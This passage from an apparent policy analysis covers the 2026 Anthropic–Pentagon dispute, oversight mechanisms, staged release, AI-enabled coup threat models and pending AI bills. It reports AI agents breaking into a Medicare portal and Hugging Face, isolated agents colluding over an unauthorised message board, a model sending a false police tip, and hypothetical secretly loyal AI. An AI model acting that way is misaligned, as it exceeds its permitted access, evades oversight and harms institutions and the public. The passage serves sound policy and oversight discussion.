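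On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

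Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Pentagon officials planned in September to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. A Korean news report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), cites the BBC as reporting on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but needed longer because so many systems, including Palantir's Maven, relied on the model.

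### May a supplier refuse?

The government's argument starts from democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and a military can't plan around software whose maker might object during a war. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call them to ask for an exception to one of the limits. If his account is right, Anthropic made a serious mistake, because this arrangement would have given company executives a part in urgent military decisions.

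Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation. According to media reports in the court record, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the Pentagon imposed the label, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop it.

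Some critics of the military share the worry about corporate power. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that private companies should not make decisions in warfare that are the responsibility of states. She applies this to both recommending targets and setting the guardrails.

Anthropic argues that a government's right to decide how it fights does not oblige every company to help. Its lawyer said at the appeal hearing in May that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A supplier may also know better than its customer where its product fails.

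"All lawful uses" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret. The law also has gaps. The Decoder reports Amodei's example of mass surveillance through commercial data. An agency might buy location records and other personal information from data brokers, then use AI to combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people.

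The two arguments are more compatible than they seemed in the dispute. A supplier can reasonably refuse to allow a use if it says so before the sale and has no control over operations afterwards. Anthropic largely met this standard, apart from the suggested telephone call, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The government was equally entitled to buy from someone else, as Lin accepted. Hegseth went much further by ordering contractors to cut off Anthropic even in work unrelated to the military. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

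The case also bears on the replacement argument, because Anthropic's refusal did not keep advanced AI out of classified work. OpenAI finalised a deal for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired, and Google and xAI soon followed. The refusal may still have affected the terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's concerns, and after public criticism he went back to Michael to rework the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The two sides then agreed on further protections against surveillance.

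Outsiders can't tell how strong those protections are. OpenAI says its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) argues that the wording still permits anything the government considers legal. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section before releasing the contract.

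The same investigation found a contract document that described OpenAI's military models as having "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say this was a rejected draft, though a government lawyer had earlier confirmed that it was the signed version before withdrawing the confirmation. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the clause, so even if it never took effect, it is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted. The dispute also shows how little outsiders can verify about a secret contract when they have to rely on the parties' own accounts.

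### Making trust checkable

The Pentagon wanted a supplier that would do as it asked. Many people outside government judge a developer partly by what it refuses to do, so the limits that make them trust a company can make the Pentagon distrust it. Checks that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the company would help both. The unplanned actions of AI agents in 2026 are a useful test of several such checks, because in most cases nobody intended harm and the difficulty was finding out what had happened.

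**Incident reporting.** In June an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). In July one of Anthropic's smaller models sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (October 2026). Anthropic was much better placed to notice the incident than the police, who had little reason to investigate the tip's source because their website had marked it as spam.

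California's SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline therefore doesn't apply to incidents that nobody has noticed, and it may reward companies for not looking hard. The law also focuses on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it probably would not have covered the false tip. A better rule would cover any unauthorised access to an outside system and require developers to keep and regularly search records of what their agents do.

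The 2026 record of outside audits is more encouraging. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. In the earlier pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research found a monitoring flaw before anyone had reported harm from it.

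Auditors still need the developer's permission to see its records, and a developer that dislikes their conclusions can stop inviting them. Khlaaf sees a conflict of interest when companies report on the risks of their own products, and wants independent assessments instead. The Pentagon created this conflict in its contracts by asking the four companies to forecast the dangers of models they hope to sell. An auditor would be more independent if a regulator chose it, the developer paid it a fixed fee whatever the findings, and the law guaranteed it access to the records.

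**Company governance.** A company can give some people inside it the power to overrule its executives. OpenAI's nonprofit board had that power and used it in November 2023 to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. He returned within five days, after investors objected and most of the staff threatened to leave. Anthropic created a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and gave it the power to choose most of the directors. The trust was in place in February 2026, when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. The directors may have had good reasons, but outsiders did not hear the deliberations and can't judge whether the trust acted as a check. This kind of governance is useful mainly when the directors also get independent information, for example from an audit.

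**Liability.** A developer that must pay for the damage its models do has a reason to prevent that damage. In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that poor safeguards had made the attack foreseeable (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). Lawsuits can also force a company to disclose documents, as Anthropic's case against the Pentagon forced the government to do.

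Liability works less well for a very large disaster, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected harm to everyone is

0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion

but the most the company can expect to lose is

0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion

A developer that could pay for only a tenth of the damage from a disaster would have a financial reason to spend only a tenth as much on preventing it as the danger justifies. Compulsory insurance could help, though insurers have little experience on which to base their prices for such a risk. When nuclear companies faced a similar problem in 1957, Congress capped their liability, which further weakened their financial incentive to prevent accidents.

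**Licensing.** A regulator could require approval before a developer trains or releases a powerful model. This is the strongest of the checks because it comes before the harm. But a licence that covered only public release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack, which took place during an evaluation, or the false police tip, which was one of several unintended actions that Anthropic found in its tests and internal use. Licensing also gives one agency the power to put a developer out of business, and the Anthropic dispute is a reason to require published criteria and a quick appeal to an independent court.

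### Staged release

Developers can also decide whom to trust when they release a model. In a *staged release*, a developer gives selected defenders access to a dangerous capability before offering it to everyone. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. The company briefed senior US officials, then gave access to partners who would use the model for defence, in a programme it called Project Glasswing.

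The reasoning is that the same skill helps attackers and defenders, but defenders need more time. An attacker has to find one usable flaw. Defenders must find the flaws, write corrections and get people to install them. Staged release therefore works only if

time before attackers get a similar model > time to find flaws + time to fix them + time to install the fixes

Suppose rivals will release an equally capable model in four months. If defenders need one month to find the important flaws and another to fix them, users have two months to install the fixes. A large bank might manage that, but a small hospital with old equipment might not.

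Staged release is easier to justify than a permanent monopoly because the advantage is supposed to end. But the case for it depends heavily on who gets early access. Anthropic, rather than a public body, chose the first recipients of Mythos, and early access could give the chosen companies a commercial advantage over those that had to wait. Giving the model to more organisations makes it more useful for defence but also harder to keep from attackers.

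The release of Mythos also undercut the official view of Anthropic, as parts of the government evidently disagreed about whether to trust the company. By mid-April the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly deploying the model, while the Pentagon was defending its supply-chain label in court. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

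### When the trusted few become too powerful

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could help a small group seize power even in an established democracy. Someone who wants to overthrow a government today needs many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials, and any of them may refuse. If AI systems could do most of that work, the group would need far fewer people. They describe three ways this might happen:

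- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law.
- Someone who helps to build a system could give it a secret loyalty, which might survive into military and government use.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Choosing trusted leaders for AI development most directly increases the danger of exclusive access. The Pentagon's interest in models that rarely refuse also raises a concern. A soldier can disobey an illegal order, and using a model trained to comply with almost anything in a soldier's place would remove that protection.

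Letting a company choose what its AI system refuses to do is also dangerous, because its executives would then decide which government orders the system obeys. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers and governments to agree on public rules against AI systems helping with a coup, and independent auditors to look for secret loyalties. They also recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions that can check one another, and avoiding a single centralised project unless other risks make it necessary.

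This advice conflicts with another way of reducing risk. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, fewer competitors lead to safer AI, and wider access to a dangerous model gives terrorists and criminals more chances to obtain it. The best compromise is probably to spread oversight more widely than the models. A small number of developers could train the most capable systems while auditors, courts and legislators had enough access to detect abuse. That would make a coup harder to prepare in secret, though the people in charge might still ignore the overseers. These scenarios are still hypothetical, and AI systems would have to become much more reliable before anyone could stage a coup mostly with them.

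Countries outside the chosen group have further reasons for doubt. The limits that Anthropic defended protect Americans from mass surveillance, and OpenAI's cover *domestic* surveillance. Neither set of limits gives people in Brazil or Germany the same protection. Australia had no part in deciding which American developers were responsible enough to run powerful agents, yet one of those agents entered its health data portal. A hospital in Kenya may use the same software as one in New York and need fixes just as early.

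Such countries could build their own systems, as Europe did with Galileo to avoid depending on GPS. Few can afford to train leading AI models, so for most of them a say in the rules is more realistic than independence. Some might accept American leadership if they shared in the benefits and had a way to complain, much as many countries accepted the unequal terms of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in return for safeguards and peaceful nuclear technology.

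### Bills in Congress and the Manchester Compact

By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Britain is acting internationally, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November that it would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026).

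| Proposal | Main feature | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations and power to block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before an advanced model's release | May miss accidents during testing |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for unintended harm to third parties | Most measures would take 18 months to start |
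| Manchester Compact | Shared principles on human control, disclosure and independent checks | Not yet negotiated |

The SAFE AI Act is best suited to the incidents of 2026. It would let evaluators inside a company see accidents that happen before release, let people harmed by an AI agent seek compensation, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But 18 months is a long time when leading developers release new models every few months.

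All three American proposals would put the new regulator in a department that answers to the president. After the Anthropic dispute, that is a significant weakness. An official could delay approval for a company that had criticised the administration, and the company might lose its lead before a court ruled. One alternative is a commission like the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946 and whose five members needed the Senate's approval and served fixed terms. But that commission had to promote nuclear power as well as regulate it, and Congress split it up in 1974 partly because the two jobs conflicted. The Commerce Department, which exists largely to help American business, could face the same conflict.

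The Manchester Compact would give more countries a say, because the G20 includes China, India and Brazil as well as the United States. It covers incident disclosure and independent checks, which the earlier declarations on military AI largely lacked. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Britain would therefore be asking other countries to accept principles that it had not yet written into its own law.

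Compliance with a broad agreement to keep humans in control would be hard to check. As with the 1963 test ban, a narrower promise might achieve more. For instance, G20 members could require their developers to tell a foreign government within days of discovering that an AI agent had entered that government's systems. Under such a rule, Australia could have started looking for damage much sooner, provided that OpenAI had noticed the breach.
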